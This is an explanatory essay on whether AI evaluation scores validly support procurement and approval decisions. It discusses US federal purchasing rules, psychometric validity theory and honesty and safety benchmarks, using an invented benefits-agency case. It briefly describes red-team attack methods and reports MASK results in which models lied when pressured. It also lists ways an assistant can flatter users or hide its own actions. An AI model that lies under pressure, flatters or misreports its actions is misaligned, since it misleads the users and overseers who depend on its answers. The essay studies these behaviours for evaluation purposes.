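# Construct Validity of Evaluation Scores in Decisions to Buy or Approve AI Systems

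## How evaluation scores enter decisions to buy or approve AI systems

An evaluation of an AI system is a test that produces a number or a verdict. Developers evaluate their systems before release and publish some of the results, and outside researchers often retest the systems after release. Buyers and regulators increasingly use these results to decide which systems to buy or approve. An agency that wants a chatbot may ask all bidders for an accuracy score and reject those with low scores. A regulator may want to see safety test results before a developer releases a new model.

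Buyers usually want to know about something they cannot observe directly, such as a system's honesty, which they have to infer from evidence like its answers to test questions. Psychologists faced the same problem in measuring intelligence and personality, and the vocabulary comes from their work. A *construct* is the attribute that a tester wants to measure, such as honesty. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. Honesty and harmlessness are also dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way when certain conditions arise. A buyer who calls an assistant honest is therefore making a claim about how it will behave in future conversations, much as someone who calls a glass fragile is making a claim about what would happen if someone dropped it.

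### Benchmarks, red teams and a bathroom scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The tester sends each item to the model, records the answer, marks it against a key and reports the average, so 910 right answers out of 1,000 give a score of 91%. Multiple-choice items are easy to mark. Free-text answers are harder, and few testers can pay people to read tens of thousands of them, so they often use a judge model, which is a second language model that grades each answer using the question and some marking instructions. Any mistakes the judge model makes affect the score.

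In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave badly. A human attacker might claim a false identity, or lead up to a forbidden request through a series of innocent ones. A program can try thousands of variations on the same trick overnight. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a person or a judge model classified as producing the unwanted behaviour. A low rate is more reassuring the harder the attackers tried.

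Figures like these can go wrong in two ways, which a bathroom scale can illustrate. Suppose a scale always reads 3 kg too high, and someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 73 each time. *Reliability* is how far a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes its incidental conditions. The scale has excellent reliability, even though its readings are wrong.

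*Validity* concerns the conclusions people draw from a measurement. If a scale always reads 3 kg too high, a dieter can still use it to see whether their weight is falling, but a boxer who has to come in under a weight limit needs the correct number. Even if the scale is repaired, a correct weight does not support a conclusion about the owner's fitness. Similarly, a model that gets 91% on an honesty benchmark every time has a reliable score, but this alone is no evidence that the benchmark measures honesty rather than, say, general knowledge.

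### A benefits agency and three assistants

In an invented example, a public agency that pays disability, housing and unemployment benefits wants an assistant on its website to answer citizens' questions. Three vendors bid, offering assistants A, B and C. A scores 91% on honesty, B 86% and C 79%. Each bid also includes a red-team report, with attack success rates of 7% for A, 2% for B and 4% for C.

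An official who cares most about honesty will choose A, while one who worries about misuse will choose B. If the agency sets a pass mark (the lowest score it will accept) of 80% on honesty, it will reject C before anyone reads its red-team report, whatever C's other merits.

The officials want an assistant that admits when it does not know whether a claimant's part-time earnings count, instead of inventing a rule, and that will not coach someone through a false claim. An error can cost a family several months of rent. The agency has to decide whether the six numbers are evidence of how the assistant will behave in such cases. If it is a US federal agency, it has to do so under rules that already give such numbers a role.

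### What US agencies ask vendors for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for federal purchases of large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from vast amounts of data to answer users' prompts in natural language. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires an LLM to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

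Both principles describe how a model behaves, which an agency cannot inspect in advance. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, sets management rules for federal agencies. In December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, told agencies to write the principles into every new LLM contract and to obtain enough information from the vendor to determine whether the model complies (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, M-26-04).

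An agency must request at least four things: the acceptable use policy, resources that help users operate the product properly, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. A card is a developer's summary of how it built the product and what risks it found. Vought notes that cards often include results on LLM benchmarks, so scores usually reach the agency this way.

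An agency that wants more assurance can ask for more. Vought's list of optional requests includes:

- benchmark scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" on ambiguous questions as against straightforward ones
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of matched prompts on political topics
- the vendor's use of red teaming to guard against biased output
- in some cases, comparisons of performance across several languages

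He adds in a footnote that agencies may decide public-facing models need additional documentation. The benefits agency would have good reason to use the whole list, because many of its callers ask ambiguous questions and many ask in languages other than English.

Vought says agencies should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can then lose the contract for default. Agencies may also use the disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation includes suitable evaluation factors, so a score can help rank bidders as well as qualify them.

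However, M-26-04 sets no passing score and names no benchmark. Its "minimum threshold" applies to documentation, so a vendor can meet it by providing a card that reports a poor score. Officials are left to decide how to get from a result such as "91% on an honesty benchmark" to the conclusion that a model is truthful.

Another objection is that the vendors themselves produce the bias evaluations and benchmark scores on Vought's list. A vendor can choose a flattering benchmark, and the memorandum doesn't require competing vendors to use the same one. A's 91% and B's 86% might come from different tests, in which case the five-point gap means very little. A vendor that reports its result on a hard test may even lose to one that reports on an easy test.

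In the memorandum's defence, developers know their models best, and M-26-04 allows an agency to specify a common benchmark or run its own trial, though it requires neither. User reports also supply some evidence from outside the vendor, but only once the assistant is in public use. The complaint still seems right about the minimum package, and it is weakest where an agency does its own testing.

Agencies often buy through resellers or software integrators, which makes the problem worse. Vought acknowledges that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer. A reseller may be able to pass on the model card for the underlying model but know little about how the developer produced the scores in it.

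### Tests the government runs itself

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, first proposed a government right to test AI systems in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of contract clause 552.239-7001. The draft would let the government run automated assessments of an AI system at any time, using its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. The contractor would have to provide the tools and interfaces for these assessments, and the government would not have to disclose its test data or methods.

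Two rounds of comment followed. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the second draft, from June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final clause, which GSA issued at the end of September. The evaluation provisions changed as follows.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
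|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty on truthfulness | "commercial efforts" to ensure it | ensure it | "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Government's right to run its own tests | yes, at any time | yes, at any time and unannounced | yes, for the same attributes |
| Government's right to suspend use | until the contractor resolves the problem | until the contractor resolves the problem | at any time |
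| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | reasonable costs, no stated cap | contracting officer sets a cap | at most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause has been mandatory since 19 October 2026. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's standing regulations ahead of formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases of chatbots, generative assistants and similar products in which the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The clause would cover the benefits agency's assistant if the agency bought it through GSA.

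*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's reading of the clause, reports that the government can still run its benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, but that the contractor now only has to make "best efforts" to supply tools for this. Testing the deployed system is better than reading a card, because the assistant that citizens use combines the model with the vendor's instructions, its filters and perhaps a search tool that looks up benefit rules. Any of these can change the answers, so a developer's score for the model alone may not describe the assistant that citizens use.

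In June, GSA wanted contractors to ensure that their systems were truthful. Now contractors must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure systems that prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. This duty concerns the contractor's conduct, but the government's tests still measure the model. If assistant A did badly on a truthfulness test, the result would not by itself prove that its vendor had been careless, because a careful vendor can build a model that makes things up. The agency could still suspend use of the assistant without proving carelessness, and it no longer needs to find a performance problem to do so.

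Some of the attributes on the government's list are also hard to define. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to the final clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomes the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles and sees it as a sign that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still hand over, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to those principles. They have also wanted to see the government's tests, and the trade group ACT (2026) asked GSA to describe its benchmarks at the time of contract.

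Evaluation continues after the contract is signed. The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that degrades truthfulness or performance, weakens guardrails or increases bias. Zava points out that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning. A contractor that seldom tests its product will identify few such changes.

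Before the contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government side-by-side access to the old and new versions for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. In the benefits agency's case, A's 91% applies to only one version of A. When the vendor moves to the next major version, the agency should get at least 30 days to check whether the score still holds. It may have less time if another company controls the underlying model. The contractor must then pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor once it becomes available.

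*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memorandum that John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, sent to acquisition leaders on 20 October 2026. The memorandum includes three templates. The office that needs the AI product uses the first to select the transparency requirements for the purchase. The second contains standard language telling vendors which documents to submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but Tenaglia lets each component tailor the language to the context and risk of the purchase. Two defence offices buying the same model could therefore ask its vendor for different evidence.

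### What European regulators ask of developers

In the European Union, evaluation results matter even when no public body is buying a system. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which is much the same as red teaming. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety and security chapter decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, evaluate the model, and report to the European Commission's AI Office on why the results justify release. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators in some circumstances.

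The Code goes beyond M-26-04 by setting requirements for the quality of the evaluation itself. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary scientific usage, a result has internal validity if it is sound for the conditions of the test, external validity if it carries over to other conditions, and reproducibility if another team can obtain it again. A developer that takes these commitments seriously has to explain why good behaviour in a laboratory test should continue among real users. American vendors don't have to explain this to provide a system card.

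A careful test whose results hold up in use can still lack construct validity, as when a developer labels a test of factual knowledge a test of honesty. The benefits agency could not rely on the Code for its own decision in any case, because the Code's safety chapter deals with large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can comply fully with that chapter without testing any answers about housing benefit.

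## Stating the claim a score has to support

The benefits agency knows that A scored 91% on honesty. To judge how good that evidence is, the agency first has to state the claim it is meant to support. An official who writes "A is honest" might mean that A seldom states falsehoods, that it admits when it does not know a rule, or that it still admits this after a claimant has spent twenty minutes pressing it for a yes. The 91% could be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for the others.

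Early testers saw validity as a fixed property of a test and usually expressed it as one correlation between the scores and something else, as Shaw and Crisp (2011) recount in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) rejected that view in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People draw many inferences from the same test, and some can be valid while others are not. A vendor that calls its benchmark "validated" therefore still has to say what it is valid for.

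Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. If a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system has reached human-level reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. So they start with the claim and ask whether it concerns something observable or a construct, and whether the tester measured that thing or something else. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the tester measured.

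The agency could write down any of these claims about A:

- **"A gives acceptable answers to about 91% of questions like those in the benchmark."** The agency should check that the benchmark covers the right questions and that the result holds in other settings.
- **"A will invent a rule for fewer than one claimant in a hundred."** This needs evidence that benchmark scores predict how often assistants invent rules in use.
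- **"A is honest."** This needs evidence that honesty produces the score, rather than general knowledge or a cautious style.

The claim about invented rules is tempting because it lets the agency drop the word "honesty". Salaudeen and colleagues allow this, following the measurement theorists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who hold that a score that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that use even if nobody agrees what construct it measures.

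Cronbach and Meehl saw a limit to this approach, because a counsellor usually has to forecast behaviour in situations that nobody has studied, and needs a general idea such as anxiety to do it. The agency has the same problem, since benefit rules change and claimants will ask things that no tester thought of. It should probably make the narrow claim wherever it can test one directly, and rely on "honesty" only for questions it can't foresee, where its evidence will be weaker.

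### The network around a construct

Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with attributes for which no outside measure is good enough to serve as the right answer. They proposed defining a construct by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs with one another, and others connect constructs with things people can observe. Without laws of the second kind, no observation could count against the theory.

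Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone can use X to predict sweating without a theory, but needs one to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations are evidence against the ambition interpretation, because a test of ambition should have produced larger ones.

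The agency can make similar predictions about honesty. In the agency's own trial, assistants with higher scores should more often admit that a rule is unclear. Teaching an assistant more benefit law should not by itself raise its score. If A outscores C on the benchmark but invents more rules in the trial, the benchmark may not measure honesty, the agency may have the wrong theory of honesty, or someone may have run the trial badly.

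A researcher can choose which explanation to pursue, but Cronbach and Meehl write that for the practical user "the burden of proof is on the test". Until there is evidence to meet that burden, they see no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on the score, which can at most suggest things to confirm by other means. Rejecting C for its 79% before anyone reads its red-team report is a terminal decision of this kind.

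They also warn that a tester and a user must mean the same thing by the construct. If one person counts only physical attacks as aggressiveness and another also counts repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. An agency that means something different by "honesty" than its vendor does can't rely on the vendor's validation and has to do its own.

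The agency has no well-developed network to use. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations". In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), Denny Borsboom called the usual product "nomological sketchwork". Salaudeen and colleagues describe an explicit network as missing for AI. The agency can still write down a few predictions and test them, but it shouldn't mistake them for a theory of machine honesty.

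### Does a harmful purchase rule make the test invalid?

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made validity a much broader idea in a 1989 handbook chapter and a 1995 article. He treated it as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. Studies of a test's content or its correlations, previously used to establish separate kinds of validity, became evidence for that judgement, as did the consequences of using the test. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies Messick's view to metrics for grading machine-written text, and counts predicting a model's real-world behaviour among the uses that need support.

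Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much narrower definition of validity. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test and does not depend on how anyone later uses the result.

Suppose the agency accepts only assistants that score at least 80% on honesty. Assistant A passes and goes live. It honestly tells many claimants that it can't be sure of the answer and refers them to a telephone line with a two-hour queue. Some give up and miss a deadline. Does this count against the honesty test?

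In Messick's view, the queue bears on whether the score is valid for this use. The best argument for including it is that the agency wanted an assistant, not a measurement for its own sake, and the purchase rule had authority because the test was reputed to be valid. If validity covers only the measurement, the test's developer can say that the queue is the agency's responsibility, the agency can reply that it used a validated test, and nobody has to examine the queue. Bad effects may also be the first sign that a test measures the wrong thing. But Messick did not think that every bad outcome made a test invalid. He was mainly concerned with harm caused by a fault in the test, such as leaving out part of the construct or letting something irrelevant affect the score.

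In Borsboom and colleagues' view, the queue is evidence only against the agency's rule. A thermometer that correctly shows a fever is still accurate even if the hospital has a foolish admissions policy. If A is honest and its honesty produced its score, the test worked, and the agency should change its rule, perhaps by adding a requirement on helpfulness. Calling the test invalid could lead the agency to discard a good measure. Borsboom complains in his thesis that validity had come to cover almost every scientific, political or ethical question about a test, while most researchers only wanted to know whether the test measured what it should.

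The two sides are closer when the test itself is faulty. Suppose the judge model marks down plain language, so that the rule excludes the assistants that people with limited English can follow. Messick would count this against validity. Borsboom's approach would also lead a researcher to the fault, because it directs validation research at the processes that produce the scores. But he defines validity only as whether a test measures the right attribute, and leaves how well it does so to other parts of psychometrics. This test could still be valid in his sense if honesty also affected the scores, so a buyer needs to know more than whether a test meets his definition.

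The disagreement matters most when the score is accurate but the rule does harm. On Messick's view, the case for using the score is incomplete until someone has studied how the rule affects claimants. On Borsboom's view, the case for the test can be complete without that study, and the agency must justify its rule separately. His separation seems more useful to a buyer because it shows whether the test or the rule needs changing, but only if the agency writes the justification, since otherwise nobody examines what happens to the queue.

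*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the framework from Salaudeen and colleagues but omits consequences, because it assesses claims and not the social effects of evaluations. That is reasonable for a literature review, since no purchase is involved. It also omits comparison with an established standard, because none exists for the constructs it covers, and a buyer should worry more about that gap.

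Borsboom's first condition is that the attribute being measured exists, but A may have nothing that corresponds to honesty, only separate habits such as hedging about dates and declining to guess at amounts. In that case, no honesty score could be valid on his account, though the agency could still make narrower claims about each habit.

### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional bodies, is closer to Messick, because it ties validity to the proposed use of a score as well as to its interpretation. It recognises five kinds of evidence, which for an honesty benchmark would answer questions like these:

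- **Test content.** Do the items cover the situations in the claim, such as questions that the benefit rules leave open?
- **Response processes.** Does the assistant reach its answers in the way the claim assumes, or has it memorised the items?
- **Internal structure.** Do the results on different items fit together as the idea of honesty predicts?
- **Relations to other variables.** Do the scores agree with other measures of honesty, and do they predict what happens in use?
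- **Consequences of testing.** What happens when the agency accepts and rejects assistants on this score?

Salaudeen and colleagues also list five types of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Their list only partly overlaps with the other five. It has no heading for response processes, but it includes external validity, which concerns whether results carry over to other settings. A vendor that says it has covered "all five" should specify which list it means.

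How much of each the agency needs depends on the claim, and the *Standards* does not require equal amounts. The simplest way to find out is to write down every step from the answers to the decision.

### From 910 answers to an acceptance

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed this method for educational tests. The tester lists the inferences that lead from the raw answers to the final decision, states what each one assumes, and looks for evidence against those assumptions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt the method to machine learning and write its general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They regard Kane and Borsboom as compatible, since Borsboom explains what it is for a test to measure something and Kane explains how to argue from the test to a conclusion.

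Suppose A's 91% comes from 1,000 questions, of which a judge model marked 910 as honestly answered. The agency's chain has four steps.

| Step | What the agency assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| From the answers to a score | The marking separates honest answers from dishonest ones | Benefits staff re-mark a sample and often disagree |
| From the score to all similar questions | The 1,000 questions are a large and fair sample, and A's developer did not train on them | A does much worse on new questions written to the same plan |
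| From similar questions to behaviour in use | Claimants' conversations resemble the test in the ways that affect honesty | A invents rules far more often in a trial with claimants |
| From behaviour in use to acceptance | The rule reflects the costs of errors, is fair to different groups and has no bad wider effects | The rule rejects an assistant that would have served claimants better than the one it accepts |

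Kane compares the four steps to the spans of a bridge, which is unusable if any span collapses. If one step fails, strong evidence for the other three does not make up for it.

Marking errors are easy to overlook. If A's invented rules sound official, the judge model might accept 40% of them. With no other mistakes, that would raise A's score to 91% when its true rate is 85%. If B's inventions were clumsy and the judge caught them all, B's score of 86% would be correct, and B would be the more honest assistant despite scoring lower. Exam boards have a similar problem when software marks written answers, and *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) extends the checks they use on human markers to generative AI.

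A scoring rule can also produce misleading scores when everyone applies it correctly. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, allowed a model five answers per image and gave full credit if one matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model shown a miniature schnauzer could answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and get full credit. A model that named two other sizes of schnauzer but not the miniature would get no credit.

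Generalizing from the test questions to all similar questions is mostly a matter of statistics. A's observed error rate is 9%, and the agency wants to know its expected error rate, the average over every question the testers could have drawn. If they drew the 1,000 questions independently and at random, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points. With 100 questions it would be nearly six, and A's five-point lead over B could easily be due to chance. These margins account only for chance differences in which questions were drawn, not for errors that arise if A's developer trained on the questions or the testers drew them from the wrong source.

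When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet benchmark in 2019 by imitating the original method of collecting images, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more strongly than claims about how accurate any model is. If honesty benchmarks behave the same way, their scores are better evidence that one model beats another than that a model is above 80%, and a pass mark depends on the second kind of claim.

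Rankings can be unstable too. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 entrants built models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When researchers resampled the test data, a different model ranked first for predicting school grades more than half the time.

To support a claim about how a system behaves in use, the agency needs facts from outside the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka split this part of the argument into an empirical question, whether performance holds up on other relevant tests, and a conceptual one, whether the test covers the essential parts of the task. A could do well on several honesty benchmarks, and the agency could still object that none of them includes a frightened claimant who wants a particular answer.

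Acceptance then depends on values as well as facts. C, at 79%, might make only small mistakes about office hours, while A's rarer errors cost families their rent. Following a rule that counts all errors equally would then mean choosing the wrong assistant, however accurate the scores are. The rule could also have wider effects, for instance if vendors start training for the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that a correct reading of a score does not by itself justify using it for a decision, and that a bad use does not show that the reading was wrong.

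When the evidence for a step is weak, they advise narrowing the claim and checking it again. The agency might begin with "A is honest" and end with "A admits gaps in the housing rules more often than B does, when people ask single questions in English". The narrower claim is less impressive, but the agency can defend it, and it shows that the other benefits and languages still need testing.

### Safety scores as proxies of proxies

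Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the reasoning behind the scores was often thin. They describe a safety score as a proxy of a proxy, because designers first replace an abstract idea such as harmlessness with a set of prompts or scenarios, and then replace the model's responses with a number. B's 2% attack success rate depends on both steps. Someone chose which requests stand for benefit fraud, and then a person or a judge model classified which replies counted as help. Both choices may be sensible, but a lower rate does not necessarily mean less fraud.

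Yu and colleagues coded the 210 benchmarks by hand and say that their counts show trends rather than exact quantities. They found that only 79 benchmarks ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. They also found that 143 test the model in isolated single exchanges, which weakens inferences about its behaviour in use. A decision to accept a system is harder to support because 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity.

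Even a large improvement in a score can be hard to interpret. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved. Toxicity scores have no physical reference points like the freezing point of water on a temperature scale. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them more than touch because the readings fitted so well with melting points and the pressure of gases. People could come to trust a safety score in the same way, but someone would first have to find similar regularities between the score and other measurements.

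As a partial repair, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% concerned sexual content. The formula gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper's table has about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Weighting by frequency widens the gap between the two categories from sevenfold on the benchmark to about 800-fold in estimated exposure.

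This adjustment still treats every failure to refuse as equally bad and assumes that ordinary requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts. The benefits agency could make a similar one using its own records of what claimants ask, which would probably be more relevant than general chatbot conversations.

In another worked example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot service. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to get round a model's safeguards (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action, the number of queries a year and the average damages. The result is about $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and an error in any of the other four numbers would change the result just as much.

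An adjustment that suits one claim can mislead a buyer who is making another. Yu and colleagues also tested models on conversations about suicide attempts by American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate could help a public health body decide where to act first, but an agency choosing an assistant for its own website should ignore it, because the same claimants will use whichever assistant it buys.

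## Defining honesty and harmlessness so that they can be tested

Suppose the benefits agency's draft contract says the assistant "shall be truthful", which is close to the wording M-26-04 tells federal agencies to use. A's vendor replies that A scored 91% on honesty. Nobody can tell whether that score satisfies the clause until the agency decides which answers count as truthful.

### From an everyday word to a number

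Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels from a word to a score. The *background concept* is everything people mean by the word, including conflicting meanings. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition of what a tester should look for and how to combine the observations. The *measurement instrument* includes the questions, the marking instructions, the judge model and the formula for the total. The *measurement* is the resulting number, such as A's 91%.

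Their example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher chooses which groups to cover, lists patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and decides to count how often each pattern occurs. The researcher does all this before hiring people to do the counting and writing their instructions. Members of the groups might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission they would find much harder to spot in scoring software. Similarly, the agency's caseworkers know better than any vendor what a misleading answer about housing benefit looks like, and they can argue about a written definition without knowing any machine learning.

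Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Values to Benchmarks* how the City of Amsterdam compared language models for government use. The city asked nine of its own experts what they wanted from a model. The first questionnaire listed factuality but not honesty. In discussion, the experts said it was acceptable for a model not to answer if it was open about its limits. The city therefore defined factuality as answering correctly and honesty as admitting when the model cannot or should not answer, and it tested the two separately.

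Many test designers do not precisely define the concept they want to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used stereotype benchmarks, whose designers defined stereotypes only loosely and left crowdworkers to fill in the rest. The workers could disagree about whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype, and this disagreement is not visible in the final score.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such weaknesses in 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. They searched 46,114 papers by keyword, used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones, and had 29 experts check the rest and answer a fixed list of questions about each benchmark that qualified. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured. The reviewers classed 48% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the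 phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. The percentages are approximate because experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

- define the phenomenon
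- measure that phenomenon and nothing else
- choose test items that represent the whole task
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the claim to construct validity

A buyer can turn each of these into a question for the vendor. Many vendors will struggle to answer, since only 53% of the benchmarks had any evidence of construct validity and only 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Bean and colleagues also suggest saying what a contested word excludes, so the agency might write that hedging every answer does not count as honesty.

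### Five things that "honest" can mean

An official who calls an assistant honest could have any of these in mind:

| The assistant is honest if | The tester compares | It can pass and still |
|---|---|---|
| its statements are true | its answers with the benefit rules | change a right answer when a claimant objects |
| its statements match what it otherwise treats as true | its answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question | repeat last year's rule every time |
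| its stated confidence fits its accuracy | how sure it says it is with how often it is right | say "60% sure" every time and be wrong 40% of the time |
| it does not flatter the user | its answers before and after the user gives an opinion | give everyone the same wrong answer |
| it does not hide its own actions | its report with a log of what it did | do a poor job and say so |

Truth and honesty differ whenever a speaker's knowledge has gaps. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a statement as truthful if it is correct, and honest if the speaker believes it. If A has learned last year's earnings limit and states it as the current one, A is honest but wrong. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system can also be dishonest while making a correct claim, if the claim conflicts with its own judgement. For example, A might believe last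 year's limit still applies but give the figure a claimant seems to want, which happens to be the new limit.

For years the best-known test in this area was TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). It measures what *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) calls "imitative falsehoods", where a model repeats a common human misconception. Larger models did worse at first because they had absorbed more of the misconceptions, but even larger ones later did better. Developers often presented such results as evidence of honesty, but a model can improve on TruthfulQA simply by learning more facts. Amsterdam counts it as a factuality test, alongside two tests of knowledge and reasoning. If A's 91% comes from a benchmark like this, it mostly measures A's knowledge.

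*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester first sends a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same fact neutrally three times and, when the answer is yes or no, adds two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. A judge model identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares the positions. The answer to the first prompt counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. People who marked 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time.

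Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, all of which developers have since superseded. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The test is useful even if a language model has no beliefs to contradict, because a buyer has reason to care if an assistant gives one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer under pressure. The scoring is a bigger problem for the agency. MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. No model openly told the truth in more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of about 73% must include at least 27 points for evasion or having no consistent belief.

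The agency is most afraid of invented rules, but if A has no consistent view on whether part-time earnings count and makes up a rule, A has not lied by MASK's definition. MASK also covers only false statements, so it misses an assistant that leaves out an important exception. Some of its examples test something other than honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including one in which the user asks for disinformation, and a model that refuses is arguably showing harmlessness.

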